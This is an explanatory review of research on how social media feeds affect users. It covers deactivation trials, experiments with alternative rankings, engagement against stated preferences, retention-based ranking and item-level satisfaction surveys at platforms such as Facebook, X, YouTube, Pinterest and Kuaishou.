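People demand a lot of money to give up Facebook, which is odd if they feel better without it. In the 2018 trial, the median user wanted $100 to stay off it for four weeks, and the mean was $180. Multiplied by 172 million American users, the mean comes to $31 billion, which economists would normally count as Facebook's monthly benefit to users. Four weeks away reduced the amount people wanted for another four weeks by up to 14 per cent, so habit or a failure to imagine life without Facebook explains some of the amount they demand, but apparently not most of it.

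Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation in *Product market traps in social media*. They asked more than 1,000 American college students to put a price on TikTok. When everyone else kept the app, users valued four weeks of access at $55 on average. But they were willing to pay an average of $24 to have TikTok switched off for the whole campus, including themselves. Including students who didn't use TikTok raised that average to $43. The results for Instagram were similar.

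The two answers are consistent, because they start from different alternatives. Write V(in, all) for a student's month on TikTok while everyone else is on it, V(out, all) for a month off it while everyone else is on it, and V(out, none) for a month in which nobody on campus has it. The average answers from users then give

V(in, all) − V(out, all) = $55

V(out, none) − V(in, all) = $24

Adding the two lines gives V(out, none) − V(out, all) = $79, so a person who is off TikTok is $79 worse off when everyone else is on it than when nobody is.

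Suppose students at one college start announcing all their parties on an app. A student who dislikes the app will pay to keep it, because leaving means missing the parties, although she was happier when the announcements were on a noticeboard. Her payment measures how bad it is to be left out, but the usual calculation treats being left out as a neutral starting point and counts the whole payment as a benefit. A company could raise that figure by making life worse for people without an account. When Bursztyn and colleagues asked students why they used something they wanted everyone to lose, the most common answer was fear of missing out.

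Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) conclude in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, the academic version of the work, that the two platforms have positive value for these students on the standard measure and negative value once harm to non-users is included. The students had real incentives to answer honestly, but it must be hard to put a price on a campus without TikTok if you have never seen one. They are also young and closely connected, so the same trap may not exist for a retired person who uses Facebook to see pictures of grandchildren.

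The finding affects how to interpret the deactivation trials, because participants left Facebook in 2018 or 2020 while most of their friends stayed. They avoided whatever is bad about the feed but also missed invitations, so the trials may understate the benefit of everyone leaving together. The trials could also overstate it, since someone who leaves alone can still hear important news from friends who stayed.

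### Changing the feed

Deactivation removes both useful and harmful posts, so it can't show whether a different choice of posts would be better. Researchers have to leave people on the platform and change the ranking to test that.

The partnership behind the 2020 deactivation trial also ran several experiments on people's feeds around the same election. The outside academics took no pay from Meta and had the final say over the analysis. Separate experiments tested a chronological feed, fewer reshared posts, fewer posts from politically like-minded sources, and the removal of political advertisements. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of these changes had a detectable effect on polarisation or other political attitudes.

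Cunningham and colleagues report that over three months the chronological feed cut time spent by 20 per cent on Facebook and 10 per cent on Instagram. It also raised the share of posts from untrustworthy sources, by 70 per cent on Facebook and 20 per cent on Instagram, because switching off the ranking also switched off the quality scores within it. A chronological feed is therefore a poor test of what engagement ranking does. It removes both the parts of the ranking that reward outrage and the parts that hold back low-quality posts, and the two effects could cancel out.

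Piccardi and colleagues (2025) later found a way to change feeds without a platform's permission. Their browser extension moved posts that expressed hostility towards political opponents further down participants' X feeds. They measured affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other, which is usually measured on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Stray and colleagues report that the gap had narrowed by 2.1 degrees after ten days. This may have worked where the Meta experiments had not because it targeted hostile posts, whereas the earlier changes affected hostile and harmless posts alike.

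Gauthier and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active X users to the platform's own ranking or to a chronological feed for seven weeks. Neither switching to the ranking nor switching away from it changed affective polarisation. But according to Pisani and colleagues, people who moved from the chronological feed to X's ranking became more engaged and shifted towards conservative positions, while people who moved the other way showed no comparable change. Turning the ranking off for a few weeks therefore did not undo its earlier effects. One likely reason is that the ranking had led users to follow conservative activists, whose accounts remained in their feeds after they switched to chronological order.

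### Five rankings on three platforms

Most of these experiments tested one change on one or two platforms. Stray and colleagues compared five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X at the same time, from September 2024 to February 2025, which included a presidential election. They chose two of the rankings themselves and took the other three from a competition among researchers.

Participants installed a Chrome extension. Whenever they opened a feed, the extension sent the text of the first posts, usually about 50, to the researchers' server, which could reorder, delete or add posts before the page appeared. The control group's posts were also sent to the server but came back unchanged after the same delay, so slower loading could not explain any difference between the groups. Each ranking had about 1,300 to 1,450 participants, and the control group had about 2,700.

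The five rankings worked as follows:

- *Uprank Bridging* moved posts and comments up if software judged that they showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity or careful reasoning. "Bridging" generally means favouring posts that people who usually disagree both approve of, and the hope was that posts with these qualities would have that appeal.
- *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* did the same and also moved insults, threats, fearmongering and moral outrage down.
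- *Challenging Stereotypes* replaced the most political fifth of posts, mostly with ones that went against expectations, such as a Democratic politician taking a conservative position.
- *Diverse Approval* replaced political and social posts with others that a language model expected both average Republicans and average Democrats to find valuable.
- *Add News* inserted posts from 95 reliable outlets of varied political leanings, up to 15 per cent of what a person saw in a day.

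The surveys covered affective polarisation, wellbeing and recent experiences on the platforms. The wellbeing section used the five statements of a World Health Organization scale, such as "I have felt calm and relaxed". For experiences, people reported whether, in the past two weeks, they had made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, seen something that affected them badly, or seen something bad for the world. In the table, a fall is an improvement for polarisation but a deterioration for experiences. Asterisks mark results significant at the 5 per cent level.

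| Ranking | Polarisation (SD) | Experiences (SD) | Wellbeing (SD) | Facebook (min/day) | Reddit (min/day) | X (min/day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.006 | −0.30 | −0.19 | +0.15 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | +0.003 | −0.37* | −0.22* | +0.48* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | +0.013 | −0.46* | −0.14 | +0.36* |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.013 | +0.06 | +0.01 | −0.51* |
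| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.016 | −0.38* | −0.04 | +0.19 |
| All five, as reported | −0.027* | −0.038* | −0.003 | −0.37* | −0.20* | +0.32* |

The polarisation result is encouraging but statistically weak. The gap between the two parties on the thermometer narrowed by about 1.5 degrees from an average of about 40, which would reverse roughly two and a half years of its long-term growth in the United States. All five estimates are in the same direction. But the trial had ten primary outcomes, which raises the risk of a false positive. A simple correction for ten outcomes would require a p-value below 0.005. The drop in reported experiences meets that threshold, but the drop in polarisation, with a p-value of roughly 0.02, does not. The thermometer result alone narrowly misses even the ordinary 5 per cent threshold.

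How much of the change is an improvement is also debatable. The estimates suggest that people felt slightly warmer towards the other party and slightly cooler towards their own, though neither shift is statistically clear on its own. The index counts both as progress. Warmer feelings towards opponents are probably good for public life, but the benefit of cooler feelings towards allies is less obvious. Trust in other people rose by 0.062 SD, which is a better sign. Empathy for the other side, support for political violence and news knowledge showed no detectable change, and *Add News* did not improve news knowledge either.

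*Add News* had the largest estimated reduction in polarisation, but also the largest estimated worsening of people's experiences. Stray and colleagues don't know why, but suggest that news is often upsetting and that the added posts came from accounts people had not chosen to follow. *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* reduced polarisation by almost as much without detectably worsening people's experiences. If that difference is real, a platform could get some of the benefit to society without making the feed worse for the viewer. It may not be real, because with about 1,400 people per ranking, the trial could reliably detect only effects of about 0.05 SD or larger for any one ranking. The trial was also too small to establish that moving toxic posts down made the second ranking work better than the first.

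The estimated effect on wellbeing is close to zero, with a 95 per cent interval from about −0.040 to +0.034 SD. This rules out an improvement as large as the one from leaving Facebook in 2020, but not a gain of 0.03 SD. A gain of that size would matter on a platform with billions of users, and this trial was probably too small to detect it.

The changes in time use are small in minutes but not in proportion. People spent about 5.6 minutes a day on Facebook in the browser and 3 minutes on X, so the reported changes are a fall of about 7 per cent on Facebook and a rise of about 11 per cent on X. The rise on X is the trial's most surprising result, because one would expect people to spend less time on a feed that is no longer ranked for engagement. However, the figures reported for all five rankings match those for the two bridging rankings alone almost to the third decimal place on every platform,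 which would be a strange coincidence given that *Diverse Approval* cut time on X by half a minute. A plain average of the five rankings gives a rise of only 0.13 minutes on X, so the headline figures may describe only the two bridging rankings. Either way, some rankings increased time on X and one clearly reduced it, so it makes little sense to speak of a single effect of "prosocial" ranking on a platform's business.

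Three other limits probably matter more. First, the extension worked only on computers. Participants spent about 8.5 minutes a day on the three platforms in the browser, while about half said they used social media for more than 90 minutes a day overall. For many of them, the experiment changed only a small part of the social media they saw.

Second, many people dropped out. Of the 17,095 who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for a week and counted as participants, and only 3,739 answered the last survey. Dropout rates were similar in every group, so the comparison is probably fair, but the results describe people who keep a researcher's extension for months.

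Third, the last survey was in January and three of the rankings started in October, so the answers reflect at most about three months of those rankings and four months of the other two.

### Why so many effects are below 0.05 SD

Results like these fit the 0.05 SD figure that Cunningham and colleagues report from their industry workshop. The evidence for that figure included the 2020 election experiments and some much larger internal tests. In 2018, for instance, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about its switch to favouring "meaningful social interactions" and compared them with a group that had kept the old ranking for six months. General wellbeing did not differ between the groups. If the groups were of equal size, the survey had a good chance of detecting an effect as small as 0.02 SD.

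Narrow outcomes are easier to change than general wellbeing. When Instagram hid the number of likes on posts, reports of negative social comparison fell by 2 per cent, but general wellbeing did not change. One platform at the workshop said it could reduce unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers, but found it very difficult to make people happier overall.

Averaging partly explains this, since it can hide large benefits as well as harms. If a change in ranking spares one user in fifty from regular harassment and raises their wellbeing by 0.5 SD each, the average over all users rises by only 0.01 SD. Surveying users about harassment would detect the change far more easily.

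The 0.05 SD figure also reflects what platforms and researchers have tried so far. Platforms mostly tested changes they hoped would keep people coming back, and the academics mostly wanted to reduce polarisation. Hardly any of them chose posts to improve viewers' lives. The figure is therefore better evidence about what the next ordinary change would do than about what the best feed someone could build would do.

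### Do feeds matter little, or do the tests miss the effect?

One reading of these results is that feeds don't matter much to how people's lives are going. The deactivation trials are the best evidence for it. Removing the platform entirely is a far bigger change than reordering its feed, yet in the largest trials it improved people's emotional state by only 0.04 to 0.06 SD. For comparison, Republicans in the 2020 sample scored 0.48 SD higher than otherwise similar Democrats. Heavier users of Facebook or Instagram also didn't gain detectably more from leaving than lighter users, although one would expect them to if the feed were doing serious damage.

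This argument is incomplete, because the effect of leaving a feed depends on the difference between that feed and whatever replaces it, and sets no limit on how good a feed could be. If someone switches from the office canteen to sandwiches from home and feels about the same, better cooking in the canteen could still make a difference.

The other reading is that feeds have larger effects, which these tests are poorly suited to detecting. The tests change one person's feed while friends, creators and newspapers behave as before, and the TikTok study suggests that other people's use can matter more to students than their own. The tests last for weeks or months, while people have used these platforms for years, and the experiment on X suggests that some effects outlast the ranking that caused them. Averaging across users can also hide large effects on some of them, possibly including young women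 on Instagram. Cunningham and colleagues themselves warn against taking null results to mean that platforms have no effect on wellbeing or society, and note that many publishers report effects of ranking that tests on individual users miss.

These are good reasons to think that the tests could miss an effect, but they are not evidence that a large effect exists. Someone could give the same reasons after any null result, however large the trial. Some of the effects that the tests could miss might also reduce the benefit. If everyone had a calmer feed, creators might add to the benefit by writing calmer posts, or erase it by learning to imitate calm.

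The first reading is well supported for the situation the trials tested, in which one adult's feed changes for a few months and everyone else's stays the same. The average effect on wellbeing is then probably under 0.1 SD and often too small to detect. These trials provide no evidence about children, since the 2020 deactivation trial and the trial of the five rankings recruited only people aged 18 and over. There is very little evidence about changes that reach a whole community over years.

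The closest thing to such a test comes from Facebook's early history. The site opened to American colleges one after another in 2004 and 2005, so Braghieri, Levy and Makarin could compare campuses that had it with campuses still waiting. Whole groups of friends joined together, so the estimate includes the effects that students had on one another. Allcott and colleagues report that access worsened students' mental health by 0.085 SD, about 40 per cent larger than their own estimate of the effect of leaving Facebook individually. This gives the second reading some support, though the effect is still small. It is also not direct evidence about ranking, because Facebook did not yet have a news feed.

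## Do clicks, viewing time and return visits show what people value?

The trials of whole feeds needed thousands of people and weeks or months to detect effects of a few hundredths of a standard deviation. A large platform collects billions of clicks and viewing times every day, at almost no extra cost. Each one is also tied to a particular person and post, as a ranking formula requires. Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which are what people's behaviour suggests they want, from stated preferences, which are what people say they want. A feed that ranks by engagement relies on revealed preferences, which often differ from stated ones.

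### The case for watching what people do

Behaviour can be better evidence of what people value than survey answers because it usually takes more time and effort. Someone may tell a survey that he wants more documentaries about glaciers because he would like to be the sort of person who watches them, but watching one takes an hour. Behaviour can also reveal tastes he would never think to mention, such as silent videos of furniture repair. Cunningham (2023), lead author of the industry workshop paper, reports in *Ranking by Engagement* that platform engineers often also argue on moral grounds that users reveal their preferences by engaging, and that it is paternalistic for anyone else to judge the quality of what they choose.

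Experiments give this view some support. According to Cunningham, an engagement-ranked feed typically raises the number of daily users by 1 to 9 per cent compared with a chronological one, and time spent by at least 10 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues report that a group of users whom Twitter kept on a chronological feed from 2016 saw about 38 per cent fewer posts a day. People return to these feeds by choice, so the ranking presumably gives many of them something they want. As in the 2020 experiments, though, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of engagement ranking.

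Some actions are better evidence of what people value than others. Participants at the workshop broadly agreed that actions that take effort or intent, such as writing a long comment, saving a post or following its author, matter more for retention than quick ones. A comment can also benefit the person who receives it, who then has a reason to return.

Engagement's main weakness is that it mostly records first impressions. Cunningham compares this to selling apples by appearance alone, which would fill the shops with beautiful apples that have little taste. A first impression covers most of what there is to judge in a joke or a photograph, but a reader clicks on a claim about a new cancer treatment before finding out whether it is true, and may never find out. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, wrote in 2018 that posts attract more engagement as they get closer to breaking the rules,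 even when people say afterwards that they don't like them.

### Two selves and a bowl of crisps

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows how a platform could misread engagement even if it cared only about its users' happiness. In its example, a party guest eats nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host might conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, when the guest was hoping somebody would take it away. Refilling the bowl would have been fine if it had held salad, but the host sees a nearly empty bowl in both cases.

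In their model, each user has two selves. Suppose a woman opens a video app after dinner. Her reflective self gets an average value v from each video for as long as she still wants to watch. After each video, she wants more with probability q and has had enough with probability 1 − q. Watching each video also means giving up W, the value of whatever she would otherwise be doing, such as sleeping. Her impulsive self ignores all this. With probability p, the video she has just seen appeals to it so strongly that she starts the next one before considering whether to stop.

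While she still wants to watch, the impulsive self makes no difference, because both selves would carry on. This part of the session lasts 1/(1 − q) videos on average, and each one leaves her better off by v − W. Once she has had enough, she can leave only when a video fails to appeal to the impulsive self. That adds p/(1 − p) videos on average, each of which costs her W and gives her nothing. Her average session length T and net benefit S are therefore

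T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The platform can measure T but not S. The table works out both for five feeds, with W set to 1.

| Feed | v | q | p | Videos per session (T) | Net benefit (S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Interests her for longer | 3 | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Harder to stop watching | 3 | 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 | 5 |
| Long-winded | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
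| As hard to stop as she will tolerate | 3 | 0.8 | 10/11 | 15 | 0 |

Three of the changes double her session from five videos to ten. One of them doubles her benefit, and the other two halve it. With the "harder to stop" feed, as with the crisps, she wanted five videos and watched ten. The long-winded feed doesn't act on her impulses at all. She keeps watching because she still needs the answer, as she would if instructions for fixing a tap were spread over ten videos when one short video would have done. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, within their model, the most engaging feed can differ from the most beneficial one only by being harder to stop watching or by holding people's interest for longer while giving them less per item.

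A randomised experiment would not help a platform that measured only session length. It would accurately measure the rise from five to ten for each feed, but the three results would look the same.

If the platform keeps making the feed harder to stop, her sessions lengthen to 15 videos and she gains nothing from them. If p rises slightly further, each visit would leave her worse off, so she stops opening the app. This baffles the platform, which saw engagement rise steadily until one of its heaviest users quit.

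Content with impulsive appeal can still be good for people. Suppose videos that are harder to stop watching are also more enjoyable, so that v = 3 + p. Her benefit then rises from 10 to about 11.5 as p goes from 0 to 0.55, then falls, reaching zero when p is about 0.94. She would be worse off on a platform that removed everything tempting than on one that allowed a moderate amount.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that a platform could test whether people are watching its feed on impulse by adding a reminder to take a break. Someone who still wants to watch will dismiss it, while someone watching on impulse may take the chance to leave, so a large drop in viewing suggests that much of it was impulsive. Autoplay makes it easier to keep watching on impulse. If switching it on increases viewing of celebrity gossip far more than viewing of science videos, the gossip probably has more impulsive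 appeal.

A platform could also ask people how long they meant to stay. On the "harder to stop" feed, people watch five more videos than they intended. But closing that gap is not a good goal on its own, because the gap is also zero on the long-winded feed and for people who never open the app.

The model shows that the same data can have opposite meanings, but not how often they do. It also assumes that people's reflective preferences are the ones that count, though someone who says she regrets watching silly clips may feel guilty about an evening well spent. Finally, it assumes that users can predict how much a visit will benefit them and open the app only when they expect a net benefit. People who open an app without thinking about it could be worse off after every visit for years.

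### What Twitter's ranking chose

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested whether Twitter's ranking picks the tweets people say they want. Over two weeks in February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, covering the screen so that nobody saw them early. At the same moment, the researchers collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed.

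Participants then answered questions about all of these tweets in random order. For each one, they rated the emotions its author expressed and the emotions they felt themselves, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If they considered a tweet political, they also rated how partisan it was and said whether it expressed hostility towards one side and how it made them feel about their own side and the other side. The chronological tweets already reflect whom people chose to follow, so the comparison isolates the effect of the ranking.

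| Outcome | Effect of Twitter's ranking (SD) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Anger felt by the reader, political tweets | +0.37 |
| Happiness felt by the reader, all tweets | +0.12 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the other side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
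| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

The ranking also increased the sadness and anxiety that authors expressed and readers felt. The researchers had predicted that it would make readers happier and less angry, reasoning that platforms test whether their rankings bring people back. Readers reported more happiness, but also more of every unpleasant emotion. The results were similar when GPT-4, a language model, replaced the readers in rating the tweets.

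The last two numbers in the table are the most relevant here. People wanted the political tweets that Twitter's ranking picked less than those they would have seen in chronological order, although Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranking increased the time people spent. Stated and revealed preferences therefore conflicted for political tweets but agreed for tweets in general. That agreement is evidence against the claim that engagement ranking simply shows people things they dislike, though the difference was small: people wanted the ranked tweets 0.06 SD more than the chronological ones.

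The audit's participants were younger than Twitter users in general and more likely to be Democrats, and they rated twenty tweets one by one, which is not how people normally use Twitter. People may feel worse about the other side only briefly after reading a tweet, and the longer experiments on whole feeds mostly found no change in affective polarisation. The ranking also influences the chronological feed, because people tend to follow accounts that the ranking has shown them.

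Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed based on stated preferences. They scored each tweet 1 if the person wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not, then kept the ten highest-scoring of the roughly twenty tweets. These tweets were less angry, sad, anxious, partisan and hostile than the ones Twitter chose.

But nearly all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. The simulated feed did not clearly improve how readers felt about the two sides, compared with Twitter's. People apparently minded insults mainly when their own side was the target. A feed that gave them what they asked for could therefore be more pleasant to read without making society less divided.

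This may partly reflect the small pool of twenty tweets, about half of which were there because Twitter expected them to attract engagement. People might have welcomed polite tweets from opponents if there had been more of them. The researchers also tried breaking ties in favour of tweets without hostility towards the other side, which greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more from their own side. The tie-break added a judgement about society that the participants had not been asked to make.

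In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) examined the feeds of 715 American users. They labelled the basic human values expressed in each post and compared them with how much X's ranking amplified it. They describe engagement as at best an indirect proxy for the values people say they hold, and trace the feed's misalignment to value tensions within engagement.

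### Ten coins and a one-minute feed

In a smaller study of news, *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026), Americans aged 18 to 24 had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight real Facebook posts and react as they normally would. Half the posts were low quality, such as a conspiracy theory or a story from an unreliable outlet. Participants then saw eight new posts of the same types and divided ten coins among them according to how much similar content they wanted in an ideal feed.

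Participants gave significantly more coins to the high-quality posts, but did not react to them more often. This could reflect an impulsive self that taps and a reflective self that spends, but at least part of the gap has a simpler explanation. Participants could tap on every post in the mock feed, whereas having only ten coins forced them to choose. Someone mildly curious about a conspiracy theory could tap on it and then spend their coins elsewhere without any inner conflict.

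The study can't show how common the gap is, because the researchers selected people who had it. They excluded four people who showed no gap, and their final sample was 20 people. They wanted to know how people with the gap explain it and what they would put in its place.

In an interview, each participant designed a feed for one of three invented people: a liberal activist, an undecided 18-year-old or a young conservative. They chose from 15 posts, then compared their feed with one that ranked the same posts by their total engagement on Facebook. The participants' feeds put more trustworthy sources near the top. They resembled the engagement-ranked feed even less than random feeds did, and most participants found their own feed more satisfying.

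Unlike the simulated feed in the Twitter audit, these feeds contained about as much political variety as the engagement-ranked one. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that ranking by stated preferences need not create echo chambers. But the Twitter users said what they wanted to see themselves, while the young adults decided what would be good for someone else to see, in front of an interviewer who had just asked about their values. People may well recommend politically balanced news to a stranger but skip the other side's posts themselves. The 15 posts were also politically balanced from the start.

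Four of the 20 participants built feeds much like the engagement-ranked one. Two did so on purpose, because they approached the task as a company would and tried to keep people on the site. The other two wanted a trustworthy feed but didn't know which outlets were reliable. When people don't know this, their stated preference for accuracy does not help a platform much unless it has another way to identify accurate posts.

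### Why return visits are better evidence

Retention means whether people keep coming back, and platforms usually measure it by counting daily or monthly active users. Cunningham argues that platforms' leaders care mainly about retention and would give up a good deal of engagement to get more of it. They set teams engagement targets largely because engagement is easier to measure.

The two-selves model may explain why retention is also a better proxy for benefit than session length. Suppose a second viewer has better things to do after dinner, so he gives up 2 for each video he watches, instead of 1. The starting feed is worth 5 to him, and the feed that interests him for longer is worth 10. The "harder to stop" and long-winded feeds would each leave him 5 worse off, so he would stay away from them. All three new feeds doubled the first viewer's session length, but only the two bad ones would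 lose visitors.

But the first viewer keeps visiting on all three, even where her benefit has fallen from 10 to 5. In the model, her visits show only that she expects the app to be better than her alternatives, not how much better. The number of visits will not fall until her benefit drops below zero.

YouTube's history shows that a platform can gain by accepting fewer clicks. Its recommendations favoured videos that attracted views, which rewarded misleading thumbnails, until it began to include watch time in 2012. YouTube says that views immediately dropped by 20 per cent, and Cunningham and colleagues report that retention rose in the long run. But watch time is ambiguous in the same way as session length in the model. YouTube concedes in its account of the change that "not all watchtime is equal", giving the example of staying up late with random videos instead of learning a language.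 According to Fortune (2019), YouTube changed its recommendations again in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", using surveys, shares and likes, and later adopted a measure called "quality watch time".

People can take a while to react to a better or worse feed, as they did when YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos and when Facebook removed quality terms from a test group's ranking. A plausible explanation is that people fall for misleading headlines many times before they decide the feed isn't worth opening. If so, a test lasting a few weeks mostly measures the appeal of the headlines, while one lasting years comes closer to measuring what people thought of the articles.

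Both results concern activity on the platform, so they show that people eventually react to poor quality, but not that better quality improved their lives. This evidence also comes too late to inform most decisions about whether to launch a change.

### Finding the posts that bring people back

Retention is also hard to use for ranking because it is measured per person, while a feed ranks individual posts. If somebody opens the app on Thursday, the platform can't tell from its records which of Wednesday's posts brought them back. A platform that wants to rank by retention, itself a proxy for what people value, therefore needs a second proxy that it can measure for each post.

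Pinterest, where people save pictures and links to personal boards, trained its ranking model to predict whether a user would save a post and then return to it (Jiang, Ordorica and colleagues, 2025, *Save, Revisit, Retain*). A return counted if the person tapped on the saved post within a week, or merely scrolled past it on their board the same day. Users tapped on only about 9 per cent of saved posts within the week. Pinterest's engineers added the prediction to the value model with a weight 1.27 times that of an ordinary save.

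Jiang and colleagues tested the ranking change for two months in 2025, with about 12 million users in each group. The number of active users rose by 0.1 per cent and total time spent by 0.39 per cent. The change very probably caused these gains, but the reasoning behind it is less certain. People who revisited a saved post sooner were active on more days in the following month, but as the researchers acknowledge, active people tend to come back sooner anyway.

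Under the new ranking, people also saved more posts about beauty, architecture and entertainment, which had high predicted rates of saving and revisiting, and fewer about finance, health and quotations, which had low ones. People save health posts often but revisit them less. If a post explains how to check a mole, a reader might save it, follow the instructions that evening and never need it again. A picture of a beautiful staircase can be worth looking at every week. Ranking by revisits favours the staircase even if the health post did the reader more good.

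The one-week window may add to the problem. Of the taps on saved health posts within the week, 18 per cent came in the last four days, compared with 11 per cent for finance posts. Returns to health posts fade more slowly, so the window probably misses more of them.

### Other reasons for coming back

People can also return out of habit. Kleinberg and colleagues note that habit may be a major cause of overuse, but their model leaves it out by assuming that yesterday's viewing has no effect on today's. Someone who has opened the same app at the same bus stop for three years may no longer consider whether it is worth opening. The 2018 deactivation trial suggested that habit explains some of people's attachment to Facebook.

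A lack of alternatives has a similar effect on the numbers. In the model, visits rise if the feed improves, but also if W falls because the viewer has less else to do. If a youth club closes, for example, the app may gain visitors without changing any of its posts. In one sense the app has become more useful to those visitors, since it now replaces something worse. But the app itself can make the alternative worse, as with TikTok among the American students, and then return visits partly measure the fear of missing out.

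Even a perfect measure of what viewers want would omit the effects on everyone else. Cunningham separates low-quality posts, such as clickbait and scams, from sensitive ones, such as abuse, hate speech and extreme partisanship. Removing low-quality posts usually helps retention, because they disappoint the people who click on them, but removing sensitive posts often hurts it. A man who enjoys reading insults about the family next door returns the next day, and the harm to the family has no effect on his visits. Platforms demote such posts anyway, partly out of principle and partly because advertisers, regulators and app stores object to them. According to Cunningham, platforms often spend around 5 per cent of their total costs on moderation.

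## Can users say which posts were worth their time?

Viewing time can't show whether a man who watched forty minutes of plumbing videos learned to fix his tap or only put off going to bed. The obvious way to find out is to ask him with an item-level survey, which is a question about one post, such as "Was this video worth your time?" Five of the seven platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe were already using such surveys.

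YouTube asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and asks those who give very low or very high ratings why. Only time spent on videos rated four or five stars counts as "valued watchtime". Arab News described a version that promoted videos people were likely to rank among the best they had watched recently. YouTube hoped this would keep people from feeling bad after hours of uninspired viewing. YouTube was still using the surveys in 2025, when Search Engine Journal quoted its employee Beaupré as saying the company wants to know how viewers feel about the time they spend, as well as what they do.

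### From a few answers to a score for every post

A platform can't ask about every post without ruining the feed. Engineers at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, put the question "Are you satisfied with this video?" at the bottom of the screen, where viewers can tap "satisfied", "dissatisfied" or "uncertain". The question appears on about 0.5 per cent of views, and people respond to fewer than 2 per cent of those (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026, *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*). So fewer than one view in 10,000 produces an answer. Someone who sees 10,000 posts in two months would answer about once, at most.

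Surveys produce few answers, but they have an advantage over likes and comments because the platform chooses at random which views get a survey, so nobody can volunteer for one. A small share of users produces most of the engagement on a platform, and organised groups can inflate it.

People can still ignore the question, and those who answer it differ from those who don't. Suppose a platform asks 1,000 enthusiasts and 1,000 casual viewers whether they liked a video. If 80 per cent of the enthusiasts and 40 per cent of the casual viewers liked it, the true figure is 60 per cent. But if only 100 enthusiasts and 10 casual viewers answer, 84 of the 110 answers are favourable, or 76 per cent. The usual correction, inverse propensity weighting, divides each answer by the probability that a viewer of that kind would answer. Each enthusiast's answer then counts 10 times and each casual viewer's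 100 times, which brings the estimate back to 60 per cent.

The platform has to estimate those probabilities. Yu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *USM*, describe how TikTok trained a second model to do so, partly from how many surveys a user had answered before. They measured how often the main model, which predicts survey answers, gave a higher score to a random view that drew an "I don't like it" than to one that did not. Guessing would score 0.5. Weighting raised the score from 0.74 to 0.77 overall, and from 0.71 to 0.86 in the quarter of cases where an answer was least likely. That quarter produces few answers, so the larger gain may be imprecise. At Google, Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues (2020), in *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias*, also found that weighting helped most where response rates were low, and that ranking by the corrected predictions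 raised satisfaction in live experiments.

Weighting corrects only for differences the platform has data on. If two people with identical histories watch the same bad video and only the angrier one answers the survey, weights based on their histories can't correct the result. *Correcting for Nonignorable Nonresponse Bias in Ordinal Observational Survey Data* (2026) examines this problem in an American election survey. The correction needed was negligible for most questions but large for life satisfaction. It is unknown whether questions about satisfaction with a video would also need a large correction.

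Random assignment doesn't remove the problem either, because the change being tested can alter who answers, as *User Sentiment as a Success Metric* (2019) points out. Suppose half of users are satisfied under both the old ranking and the new one, and 2 per cent of all users answer the survey under the old one. If the new ranking raises the response rate to 3 per cent among satisfied users and leaves it at 2 per cent among the rest, reported satisfaction rises from 50 to 60 per cent although no more users are satisfied.

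The next step is to train a model that predicts how people would have answered about all the other posts. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes one for short videos on Facebook. Every day, in randomly chosen viewing sessions, Meta asks viewers to rate how well a video matched their interests on a scale from 1 to 5, then reduces the answers to yes or no. A small model learns which combinations of the main ranking model's predictions, such as those for likes and viewing time, go with a yes. Viewers agreed with 48.3 per cent of the matches identified by Meta's older rules of thumb and 63.2 per cent of those identified by the new model.

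A predicted survey answer is largely a reweighting of predicted engagement, tuned to match what people say in surveys. This can be an improvement, because the model can learn from the answers that finishing a video means little unless the viewer also follows its maker. But if two viewers respond to a video with identical behaviour and only one is glad to have seen it, the model will have trouble telling them apart.

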